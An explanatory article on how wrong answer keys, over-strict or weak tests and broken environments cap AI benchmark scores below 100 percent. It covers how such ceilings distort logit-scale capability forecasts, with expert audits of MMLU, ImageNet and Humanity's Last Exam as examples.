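# Label errors and score ceilings in AI benchmarks near saturation

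## Pass rates, the logit scale and the ways an item can be faulty

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers and outside evaluators use to measure what a model can do. The result is usually a single percentage, which people use to rank models and to judge how fast the field is moving. Both uses assume that a model that did everything right would score 100. On many benchmarks it would score less, because some questions have a wrong stored answer or no answer, and some correct responses fail because the marking is too rigid. These faults mattered little while the best models scored 40 or 60 percent, but once models come within a few points of the highest score that correct work can earn, the published score can stay flat while they keep improving.

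An item is one task in a benchmark, such as a school arithmetic problem or a bug to fix in a large program. Each item has an answer key, which can be a single stored answer, a full reference solution or a set of test programs. The grader compares the response with the key and decides whether it passes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, describes the usual kinds of grader. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option science questions, a short script searches the response for the chosen letter. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, a second language model judges the answer. The pass rate is the share of items that the grader passes.

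Coding benchmarks have the most elaborate graders. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, then writes a change without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others check that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit for a problem only if every test passes.

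### Why a pass rate cannot rise in a straight line

SWE-Bench Pro is a harder benchmark of the same type. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, frontier models went from 23.3 to 80.3 percent on its 731 public tasks in eight months, or about seven points a month. Three more months at that pace would take the score past 100 percent, so the monthly gains have to shrink whether or not the models' improvement slows.

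A benchmark score usually starts to level off well before 100%, because items differ in difficulty. A modest improvement lets a model solve many more items when many are only slightly too hard for it, but only one or two more when just the hardest few remain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore models the score as an S-shaped function of capability, roughly straight in the middle and flat at both ends. Epoch AI points out that models now move through the middle range so quickly that no single benchmark can show a long-run trend.

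A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close together near the top of the scale that it no longer separates them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) measures this by the standard deviation of scores among models of about the same date, which approaches zero as the benchmark saturates. Scores often level off at around 90 to 95 percent, and researchers then attribute the remaining errors to bad items and move to a harder benchmark. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found that bad items explained only some of these errors and that others were real model failures.

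### The logit

Forecasters who want a straight line need a scale with no top. The usual choice is the logit. Divide the pass rate p by the failure rate 1 − p, which gives the odds of a pass, and take the natural logarithm:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Pass rate | Passes per failure | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

Pass rates below 50 percent give negative values, so 10 percent is −2.20. The scale stretches differences near the ends much more than in the middle. Going from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.41, while going from 89 to 99 adds 2.50. Near the top, every halving of the failure rate adds about 0.7. That seems a reasonable way to count progress, but on a benchmark of 100 items, one extra pass adds 0.04 at 50 percent and 0.70 at 98 percent, so a single bad item can strongly affect a trend.

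On this scale, SWE-Bench Pro scores rose by 2.60 in eight months, from −1.19 to 1.41. The same gain over the next eight months would bring them to about 4.0, a pass rate of about 98 percent. That score is possible in principle, but only if correct work can earn it, and OpenAI now estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

The logit also has a basis in item response theory, which *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes as placing test-takers and items on one shared scale and predicting each result from the two positions. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the logit of the chance of a pass equals the test-taker's ability minus the item's difficulty. *CWE-bench* (2026), a security benchmark, fits this model to eleven AI agents that each attempted 250 tasks four times. The estimated difficulty of 66 tasks was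 above the strongest agent's ability, which means that agent has less than an even chance of passing each of them under the model. A plain Rasch fit does not separate faulty items from hard ones, so if broken tests make a task impossible, the task is rated as very hard.

A second argument starts from how language models produce text. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) assumes that an answer takes T tokens (word fragments), all of which must be correct, and that the loss per token falls as a power of compute, C. Accuracy is then exp(−A·T·C^−α), where A and α are constants. When accuracy is high, the failure rate is close to A·T·C^−α, so the logit is close to α·ln C − ln(A·T), a straight line against the logarithm of compute. At lower accuracy the fit is worse, because the full curve is a Gompertz function, an S-curve with a different shape from the logistic. The logit is best treated as a good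 approximation near the top of the scale, where faulty items also do the most damage.

Trend lines for dangerous capabilities are meant to give early warning. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that reliable forecasts would let developers act before a risk materialises, but doubts that evaluations can yet provide them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that large studies of whether a model helps people do harm can take months. It proposes estimating the answer for new models from benchmark scores, with human trials as spot checks and whenever the estimate crosses a set threshold. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a European Commission taskforce discussed how companies should estimate when their systems might reach riskier levels of capability.

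TakeOverBench, a website that tracks benchmarks tied to dangers such as chemical weapons development, uses logistic curves to project record scores wherever the score has an upper bound. A logistic curve that levels off at 100 percent is a straight line on the logit scale. If the benchmark's real limit is lower, a straight line won't fit, and steady progress will look like a slowdown.

### How items and graders go wrong

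The simplest fault is a wrong key. In one item from SVAMP, a set of school word problems, someone has 14 bags with an equal number of cookies in each, and 28 cookies and 86 candies in total. The question is how many bags of cookies there are. The answer is 14, but Vendrow and colleagues found that the key gives 2, the number of cookies per bag. A model that answers the question as written is therefore marked wrong, while one that divides 28 by 14 because similar problems call for division is marked right.

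Other items have no right answer. In a problem from GSM8K, another school mathematics set, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and then a farmer spreads 40 new cows over "the twenty stalls". The task is to find how many cows are in eight of the stalls, but the problem gives two different numbers of stalls. An item in the high-school mathematics part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, refers to a curve "given parametrically by the equations" but omits the equations. A model can still guess among the four options. Vendrow and colleagues corrected wrong keys but deleted items like these because many had no simple fix.

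An item may also have several defensible answers but a key that accepts only one. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a re-examination of a benchmark for building data pipelines, gives the example of a column described as "total amount". This could mean the total before tax, after tax or with shipping, and the model is not told which one the key uses.

Other items have tests that are stricter than the task. One SWE-bench Verified item requires type hints to appear in diagrams of a program. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so they crash on a working solution that uses another name. A second item describes one bug in a mathematical routine, but its tests check fixes for three. The same problem occurs with plain text answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a grader that accepts "4" and rejects "4.00". *Who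 Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a task that requires drugs to be given in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, while the checking script looks for the drugs' names. Several rounds of human review had missed the mismatch.

Tests can also be too weak. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix passes. If the description of the mathematical routine above listed all three bugs but the tests checked only one, a model could get full credit for fixing just that one.

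Finally, the environment the model works in may be broken. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that agents attempting tasks in AssistantBench, which uses the open web, ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out.

Telling a faulty item from a merely hard one takes judgement, especially when information is missing. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) counts a missing assumption as a fault only if the answer depends on it and a reader could not work it out unambiguously from the problem. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had its reviewing agents read the surrounding code first, since a programmer can often resolve an unclear request that way. A stricter or looser rule about missing information will change how many faulty items an audit reports.

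### Faults that recur and errors that do not

All of these faults are in the benchmark itself, so they persist from run to run. Other marking errors can affect different items each time. When Epoch AI ran open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies, some calls hit a rate limit, some replies broke off early and a few ran past a ten-minute timeout. After up to three retries, Epoch scored these as failures in that experiment.

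Averaging repeated runs helps with the second kind. Evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results. This is justified because Epoch's scores for one model ranged from 74 to 80 percent across different prompts and settings, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much.

Averaging repeated runs reduces random scatter but doesn't correct the bias from lost replies. Suppose a model solves all 100 items on a benchmark, but five items have wrong keys and each reply to the other 95 has a 2 percent chance of being lost. Single runs will scatter around 93.1 percent with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Averaging 16 runs cuts that to about 0.3 points, but the average stays near 93.1 because a lost reply can only lower the score. To reach 95, the evaluator has to rerun the lost calls, roughly as Epoch AI does before publishing a score, though this can't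 recover the five points lost to wrong keys.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and more than half had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Repeated runs do not remove such faults, but a fault need not cause a failure every time. For example, if the tests require a function named `get_annotation` and the description doesn't mention it, a model that happens to choose that name can still pass.

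A broken environment can make an item fail on some runs or on every run. A website the item depends on may be down for an hour or permanently offline. In the original SWE-bench, some tests could fail because of the operating system or the Python version, so one laboratory might fail the same items on every run while another never failed them.

Four quantities describe how faulty items and graders affect a score. The observed pass rate, p, is the published figure. The underlying pass rate, q, is the share of items the model would pass if every item and grader were sound. The false-fail rate, b, is the rate at which correct work is marked wrong. The false-pass rate, a, is the rate at which wrong work is marked correct.

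Two other figures are easily confused with b. The first is the share of faulty items, which usually differs from b because a model may read an ambiguous question the way the key's author did. The second is the share of failures that are undeserved. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports that 15.3 percent of the failures it audited were undeserved, which would be about 3 percent of all tasks for an agent that fails a fifth of them.

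False fails set the ceiling, the highest pass rate that correct work can earn on the benchmark as it is marked. False passes and lucky guesses set the floor, the pass rate of a model without the ability being tested. Random guessing among four options gives a floor of 25 percent. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, which documents an index combining many benchmarks, describes rescaling scores so that guessing counts as 0 and, where the error rate is known, the highest attainable score counts as 1.

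## How a ceiling bends a straight trend

The published score p adds up two kinds of pass: correct work that the grader accepts, (1 − b)q, and wrong work that it accepts by mistake, a(1 − q). Together they give

p = (1 − b)q + a(1 − q) = a + (1 − a − b)q

Economists use the same formula for surveys in which people misreport a yes-or-no fact. Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, study households that receive food stamps, some of which do not tell the interviewer. They cite a 1998 result that, when errors are unrelated to anything else about the household, an effect measured in the faulty data is the true effect multiplied by 1 − a − b. On a benchmark with a = 0 and b = 0.05, a ten-point rise in q therefore appears as a rise of 9.5 points anywhere on the scale. Marking errors of this kind make a straight trend in percentage scores less steep but do not bend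 it. The bend appears when a forecaster takes the logit of p as though 100 percent were attainable.

### The slope of the naive logit

Take a = 0 first, so that the ceiling is c = 1 − b and p = cq. The "naive logit" is the logit of the score as published, with no allowance for the ceiling. The algebra is simplest in odds. If O = q/(1 − q) stands for the true odds of a pass, the published odds are

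p / (1 − p) = cq / (1 − cq) = cO / (1 + bO)

When O is small compared with 1/b, the denominator of the last fraction is close to 1. The published odds are then about c times the true odds, which lowers the logit by a constant (0.05 for a ceiling of 95 percent) and does not change the slope of a trend. When O is large compared with 1/b, the numerator and denominator grow almost in proportion, and the fraction approaches c/b. The naive logit therefore never exceeds ln(c/(1 − c)), which is 2.94 for a ceiling of 95 percent.

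Between these two extremes the slope falls gradually. For a small change, each unit of true logit raises q by q(1 − q), each unit of q raises p by c, and each unit of p raises the naive logit by 1/(p(1 − p)). Multiplying the three gives

c · q(1 − q) / (cq(1 − cq)) = (1 − q) / (1 − cq)

The numerator of this fraction is the share of items on which the model is actually wrong, and the denominator is the share it fails on the published score. The slope of the naive logit is therefore the true slope multiplied by the fraction of failures that are real errors. If nine in ten failures are real errors, the naive slope is nine tenths of the true slope.

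The same fraction also equals 1/(1 + bO), which is one half when O = 1/b. The published score is then (1 − b)/(1 + b).

| False-fail rate b | Ceiling | Highest possible naive logit | Published score at which the slope has halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 4.60 | 98.0% |
| 2% | 98% | 3.89 | 96.1% |
| 5% | 95% | 2.94 | 90.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 2.20 | 81.8% |
| 30% | 70% | 0.85 | 53.8% |

The values in the last column are lower than one might expect. With a ceiling of 90 percent, a trend has already lost half its slope at a score of 82 percent, when scores still seem to have plenty of room to rise.

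### Seven years of steady progress

Suppose a benchmark has a ceiling of 95 percent and the best model's true logit rises by exactly 1 each year.

| Year | True logit | Underlying pass rate q | Published score p | Naive logit | Gain in naive logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 47.5% | −0.10 | |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 69.5% | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 83.7% | 1.63 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 3 | 95.3% | 90.5% | 2.25 | 0.62 |
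| 4 | 4 | 98.2% | 93.3% | 2.63 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 2.82 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 6 | 99.8% | 94.8% | 2.90 | 0.08 |

The improvement in the last year is as large as in the first, but the naive logit shows less than a tenth of it. Suppose the benchmark has 500 problems, and correct answers to 25 of them are always marked wrong. Between years 5 and 6, the model's expected failures on the 475 sound problems fall from 3.2 to 1.2, a drop of almost two thirds. The published count includes the 25 faulty problems, so it falls from 28.2 to 26.2, or 7 percent. Both counts fall by two, but near the top of the scale the logit depends on the proportional fall in failures, which the 25 permanent failures make much smaller.

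A ceiling can make an acceleration look like a slowdown. If the pace of progress doubled after year 4, so that the true logit rose from 4 to 6 in a single year, the naive logit would rise by 0.26, compared with 0.38 the year before.

This matters when benchmark data is used to detect accelerations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests its detection method on simulated models whose rate of improvement suddenly increases. It discards simulated scores below 5 or above 95 percent, which removes the flattest parts of a curve that runs from 0 to 100. On a benchmark with a ceiling of 95 percent, the same filter would keep all seven scores in the example, including the three or four where the curve is almost flat. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that errors in a benchmark could make scores level off below 100 percent.

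### What a fitted line would forecast

Someone in year 4 who distrusts the oldest results might fit a straight line to the naive logits of years 2, 3 and 4. The line's slope is 0.50 a year, half the true pace. It passes the ceiling at about year 4.5 and reaches 97.5 percent in year 6. That forecast is too high for the year 6 published score (94.8 percent) and too low for the underlying pass rate (99.8 percent).

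How bad the forecast is depends on which years go into the fit:

| Years in the fit | Slope per year | Year in which the line reaches 99% | Forecast for year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.87 | 5.4 | 99.9% |
| 2 to 4 | 0.50 | 7.9 | 99.1% |
| 4 to 6 | 0.13 | 18.7 | 96.0% |

The underlying pass rate reaches 99 percent at year 4.6, and the published score in year 8 is 95.0 percent. Newer data make the forecast of the published score more accurate but the forecast of what the model can do less accurate, so a forecaster who checks the method only against published scores would think it was improving.

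Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made forecasts of this type for real benchmarks. They predict a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, as a straight line in release date. They then convert the rating into a benchmark score with a logistic curve. For SWE-bench Verified, they used a curve with a maximum of 100 percent and forecast scores of 87 percent for January 2026 and 90 percent for around March 2026, both for agents with well-optimised tools and prompts. OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found serious faults in more than half, or at least 70. If correct solutions to those 70 always failed, the ceiling would be at most 86 percent and neither forecast could come true. This is a strong assumption, since a model can sometimes pass a problem with faulty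 tests by luck.

Pimpale and colleagues give a 95 percent interval for reaching the 90 percent mark that runs from October 2025 to September 2027. They computed it by resampling their data 10,000 times with the ceiling fixed at 100 percent, so it doesn't include uncertainty about the ceiling. They did set a different ceiling for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, because its makers had estimated the highest achievable score. Their backtests, in which they predicted newer models' results from older ones, are also weak evidence about ceilings. Some test windows were only two months long, and a backtest can't show a ceiling that scores haven't approached yet.

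Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) made a more direct check in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted curves to the smaller training runs and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Their curve assumes that −ln(accuracy) falls as a power of compute. A ceiling bends the trend on this scale much as it does on the logit scale, because it adds a constant −ln c that more compute doesn't reduce. With a ceiling of 95 percent, the slope on their scale halves at a published score of 90.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent on the logit scale. They ran the fit once with the maximum fixed at 1 and once with it left free.

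| Benchmark | Fitted maximum | Average error, maximum fixed at 1 | Average error, maximum left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.903 | 1.5 points | 0.2 points |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 0.912 | 3.0 points | 0.8 points |
| LAMBADA (predicting a last word) | 0.947 | 2.6 points | 1.7 points |
| WebQS (factual questions) | 0.510 | 1.7 points | 0.3 points |
| LBPP (programming) | 1.000 | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |

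The first three rows are what one would expect if the naive fit had ignored real ceilings. The last two show that a better short-range forecast does not prove that the fitted ceiling exists. On LBPP the free fit settled on a maximum of 1, so the smaller error must have another cause, probably the switch from least squares to a fitting method that gives less weight to outliers. On WebQS the forecast improved a lot with a maximum of 0.51, but Krajewski and colleagues consider that value unlikely to be correct because their models scored far from the top.

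Researchers who study perception met this problem much earlier. They plot how often an observer answers correctly against the strength of a signal, and the curve levels off below 100 percent because observers' attention sometimes lapses. An abstract by the psychologist Nicolaas Prins, posted by the University of Mississippi, reports earlier findings that assuming no lapses when fitting the curve can severely bias estimates of both its slope and its threshold, the signal strength at which performance reaches a given level. In AI forecasting, the slope corresponds to the pace of progress and the threshold to the date when models reach a given capability.

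Dividing the score by the ceiling before taking the logit would straighten the line, but a ceiling set too low bends it upwards. Prins found systematic biases even when he estimated the lapse rate as part of the fit.

The size of the problem also depends on how the forecaster fits the curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* minimises squared errors in the percentage score, so a five-point shortfall counts the same at 95 percent as at 50. A 95 percent ceiling on one benchmark would therefore distort this fit less than it would distort a line fitted to logits. The ceiling would also be hard to notice, because the fit's mean squared error corresponds to a typical miss of about 10 points. A curve that rises in a straight line and stops abruptly at 100 percent fits the same data about equally well, so the data are weak evidence about the exact shape near the top.

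### Faulty items among the failures

As scores bend toward the ceiling, faulty items make up a growing share of the model's failures. Suppose 5 percent of items are faulty and the model always fails them, and it passes a share q of the others. Its total failure rate is 0.05 + 0.95(1 − q). As the model improves, the second term shrinks and the first stays at 0.05.

| Underlying pass rate q | Published score | Share of failures that fall on faulty items |
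|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 51% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |
| 99.9% | 94.9% | 98% |

These shares are slightly higher than the shares of undeserved failures, because the model would have failed some of the faulty items even if they had been sound. At q = 50 percent, it would have failed half of them anyway, so only 5 percent of all failures are undeserved. At 95 and 99 percent, the undeserved shares are 49 and 83 percent, close to the figures in the table.

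Most of a weak model's failures are therefore real mistakes, while most of a strong model's failures on the same benchmark come from faulty items. The share of faulty items among a model's failures is not an estimate of their share in the whole benchmark. For example, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found a high share of faulty problems, but it examined problems that a strong model had trouble with. The share among all 500 may be much lower.

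### Magnification at both ends

So far b has been 5 percent, but near the top even a very small marking error rate matters. One percentage point moves the logit by 0.04 at 50 percent, about 0.11 around 90, about 0.21 around 95 and 0.70 at 98. If one item in a hundred is faulty, a model with an underlying pass rate of 50 percent loses half a point, or 0.02 on the logit scale. A model at 99 percent drops to 98.0, which doubles its apparent failure rate and lowers its logit by 0.70. If progress runs at one logit a year, that drop equals more than eight months of progress.

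The floor causes the same problem in reverse at the bottom of the scale. With b = 0 and a floor of a, the slope of the naive logit relative to the true one is q/p, the share of passes that go to correct work. Suppose the grader passes 1 percent of wrong work and the model's underlying pass rate rises tenfold, from 0.1 percent, where fewer than one pass in ten is genuine, to 1 percent. The true logit increases by 2.31, but the published score rises from 1.1 to 2.0 percent and its logit increases by only 0.60.

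This is a particular concern when a test is meant to give early warning, because the first signs of a new ability appear at the low end, where the floor delays them. Once q is well above a, the naive logit nears the true logit and rises at almost the same pace, and a forecaster who had been watching the flat part would see an apparent sudden acceleration.

Multiple-choice benchmarks have a much higher floor. With four options and a false-fail rate of 5 percent, p = 0.25 + 0.70q, and the naive logit moves at no more than 77 percent of the true pace. It reaches that maximum at q = 67 percent and is slower on both sides. Most forecasters rescale the scores to allow for guessing. Krajewski and colleagues also rescale, but for several benchmarks they measured the floor with ten very small models instead of assuming it, and got values from about 0.22 to 0.53. They excluded runs that scored within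 five points of the floor from their main fits because results there were too noisy.

### When the assumptions fail

The simple model assumes that faults are unrelated to difficulty, that the grader always fails faulty items, and that b is the same for every model. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly.

Start with difficulty. Suppose a model passes items strictly in order from easiest to hardest, and the faulty 5 percent are all at one end. The naive logits in the seven-year example would then be as follows:

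| Year | Faults spread evenly | Faults in the hardest 5% | Faults in the easiest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 2.00 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.94 | 2.23 |
| 4 | 2.63 | 2.94 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 2.82 | 2.94 | 2.81 |
| 6 | 2.90 | 2.94 | 2.89 |

Faults in the hardest items don't lower the score at first, because the model would have failed those items anyway. The score follows a straight trend until year 3 and then abruptly stops rising, with no gradual bend to warn the forecaster. Faults in the easiest items lower the score from the beginning, but after year 2 the curve is almost the same as with evenly spread faults. Real benchmarks presumably fall somewhere between these two cases. OpenAI's audit can't show where SWE-bench Verified falls, because it covered only problems that were difficult for its model.

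The second assumption, that the grader always fails faulty items, is clearly wrong for some benchmarks. If OpenAI's estimate that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro is broken holds for the public tasks, a model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests partly explain these passes.

If correct work passes faulty items at some fixed rate, the curve keeps its shape but has a higher ceiling. The same happens in the perception experiments that *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* analyses, where an observer has to say which of two intervals contained a signal. An observer whose attention lapses still guesses right half the time, so a lapse rate of 5 percent lowers the top of the curve by only 2.5 points. On a benchmark, 5 percent of faulty items with an even chance of passing would put the ceiling at 97.5 percent, and the slope would halve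 at a score of 95.1 percent instead of 90.5 percent.

The third assumption matters most for trends, because a change in b over time can look like a change in ability. Meyer and Mittag show that, in surveys, false negatives at high values of a variable reduce its estimated effect, while those at low values increase it. If the variable is a model's release date, false fails flatten the trend when they mostly affect newer models and steepen it when they mostly affect older ones.

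The effect can be large. Suppose two models both have an underlying pass rate of 90 percent. If the older one loses 10 percent of its correct answers to a strict grader, and the newer one loses only 2 percent because it has learned the expected format, they score 81.0 and 88.2 percent. The naive logit rises by 0.56 although the underlying pass rate hasn't changed. A real improvement can also be hidden. If the underlying pass rate rises from 90 to 95 percent while the share of correct answers lost to the grader rises from 2 to 7 percent, the true logit rises by 0.75 but the naive logit rises by only 0.01.

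The ceiling could plausibly move in either direction as models improve, even if graders' error rates don't depend on whose work they mark. It would rise if a model learned which reading of an ambiguous question the key's author had in mind, or memorised the key. But some wrong keys, like the one for the SVAMP item about bags of cookies, match the answer a careless reader would give. If enough items are like that, the ceiling falls as models improve. Between years 4 and 5 of the example, a fall in the ceiling from 95 to 93.9 percent would cancel the gain in the published score.

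It is therefore risky to infer a fault rate from the shape of a curve. When scores settle at 93 percent, the simple model allows any false-fail rate from 0 to 7 percent, with a matching underlying pass rate between 93 and 100 percent. In *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*, Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026) derive a similar result for clinical prediction when irrelevant content sometimes replaces a patient's data. If the best attainable accuracy, averaged over the two classes of patient, is 85 percent, the replacement rate could be anything from 0 to 30 percent, because the plateau depends on both that rate and how well good data could separate the two classes.

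Perception research draws the same distinction. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* fits a curve with a floor and a ceiling to judgements about how fast flashes or beeps come. Errors on the easiest signals could come from lapses, but also from poor sensitivity or too narrow a range of signals, so the paper checks whether adding lapses improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters.

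The main alternative to faulty items is a group of sound items that are far too hard for current models. If 5 percent of the items were like that, all seven scores in the example would be the same. The scores would differ only once a stronger model started to solve the hard items and scored above 95 percent. Even then, the rise could mean that models have learned to pass faulty items, so someone has to read the items to find out which explanation is right.

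## Expert audits of answer keys and tests

People who check benchmark items by hand report very different fault rates. One audit found faults in 0.15 percent of a set of handwritten digits, while another found them in 57 percent of the virology questions it sampled from MMLU. Part of this difference is real, since labeling a digit correctly is much easier than writing a sound virology question. The rest comes from how the auditors chose the items, who read them and what they counted as a fault.

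### Ten classic test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels in ten test sets that researchers had long used to compare image, text and audio classifiers. Those sets are now outdated, but auditors still use the same method, in which software flags suspicious items and people check only those.

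The software used confident learning, which starts from a trained classifier's probability for each possible label of an item. From these probabilities, it estimates how often items of each true class carry each wrong label, such as how often pictures of tigers are labeled "cheetah". These estimates imply a total number of errors, and the method flags that many items, starting with those whose stored label has the lowest probability compared with the most probable alternative.

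Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then reviewed each flagged item. They could choose the stored label, the software's predicted label, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted an item as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with the stored label.

On average across the ten sets, 51 percent of the flagged items were errors by this rule. Errors made up 0.15 percent of MNIST (the handwritten digits), 5.8 percent of the 50,000 ImageNet photographs and an estimated 10.1 percent of QuickDraw's 50 million sketches, of which workers checked 2,500. The average error rate across the sets was 3.3 percent, which is a lower bound because nobody checked the items that the software had not flagged.

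Not every "error" here is a wrong label, however. Of the 2,916 ImageNet photographs that failed the test, workers agreed on a different label for only 1,428. They judged that both labels applied to 597 and neither to 293, and reached no majority on 598. On IMDB, a set of film reviews sorted into positive and negative, they agreed on a replacement for 173 of 725. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that even unanimous corrections were sometimes wrong.

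Correcting the labels of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image dataset, did not change the models' ranking. But on the mislabelled images alone, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often, apparently because they had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. The same wrong labels can therefore lower one model's score more than another's, which violates the assumption that the false-fail rate b is equal for all models.

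### MMLU-Redux

For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) drew 100 questions at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and 14 experts read the 5,700 questions between them. Because they did not use software or model failures to select questions, the share of faulty questions is an estimate for the whole benchmark and not just a lower bound.

The experts checked, in order, whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the key listed that option. Where they could, they traced a question to its original source. More than 9 percent of the sampled questions had a fault. The estimate for the full benchmark is lower, at 6.49 percent, presumably because the worst subjects make up a smaller share of it than of the sample, which had 100 questions from each subject.

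In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty. About a third had a wrong key, often on something as simple as the description of a pandemic, which suggests that someone miscopied the answers from a textbook. Copying also damaged the college chemistry questions, where part of a long question sometimes became option A and the real option D disappeared. One econometrics question refers to "equation 16" but doesn't include the equation.

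Other faults are more debatable. The professional law questions assume American law without mentioning it. One published source supports the answer key for a "global facts" question about corruption in Ethiopian political parties, but another contradicts it.

Gema and colleagues measured how far three of the reviewers agreed on five subjects, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether a question had any fault, kappa was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. If two reviewers each flag 57 percent of the virology questions, a kappa of 0.67 means they disagree on about one question in six.

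Removing the faulty virology questions moved Llama 3.1 405B from eighth to joint first among ten models. Its rank of 16th on all questions makes the rise look larger, but that rank comes from a leaderboard of more than 50 models. With the faulty questions included, the ten models scored between 55 and 60 percent, with Llama at 57, and a difference of one or two answers decided the order. On the 43 sound questions, they scored between 86 and 93 percent, or 37 to 40 right answers, and four of them shared first place.

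In the same comparison, GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91 percent on all questions to 43 percent on the sound ones. Removing faulty questions could cause this drop only if at least 84 of the 100 questions were faulty, far more than in virology. A failed run or answers in an unexpected format seem more likely causes.

Models also gave the keyed answer to many of the faulty questions. In professional law and formal logic, they did so about as often as on sound questions, or more often. Gema and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised the answers. A simpler possibility for law is that the models assume American law, as the question's author did, and so usually give the keyed answer.

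### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 specialists to be harder than MMLU. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the contributors, describes the selection process. Before any person reviewed a question, the contributor had to try it on several leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with a short written answer went forward only if every model failed it, while a multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered it correctly.

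A question with a wrong key is more likely to get through this procedure, because even a model that solves the problem won't match the key. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models. If 3 percent of the attempts (2,100) had a wrong key and all of these got through, they would make up 16 percent of the 13,000. The 3 percent is an assumption, and some attempts were probably new versions of the same question, but a filter that passes fewer than one question in five can multiply the share of wrong keys by about five.

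Human review should have removed some of the errors. The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but the organisers did not expect them to verify each solution in full. They mainly checked whether a question met the guidelines. After the release, the organisers asked the public to report errors.

The organisers also ran two audits before release. In each, students from leading American universities solved 200 questions in full. When a student flagged an error, organisers, authors and auditors discussed it until they agreed. The organisers used the first audit to find common types of bad question, which they then removed or revised throughout the set. After the second, they estimated the "expert disagreement rate" for the public set at 15.4 percent.

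FutureHouse, an outside research organisation, reported a much higher figure for the exam's biology and chemistry questions. It combined human review with AI analysis and found that published literature contradicted about 29 percent of the answers, or showed them to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

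The exam's makers replied with a peer review of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found disagreement on about 18 percent of them. The figure rises to 25 percent if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. The counting rule could therefore account for more than half of the gap between 18 and 29 percent.

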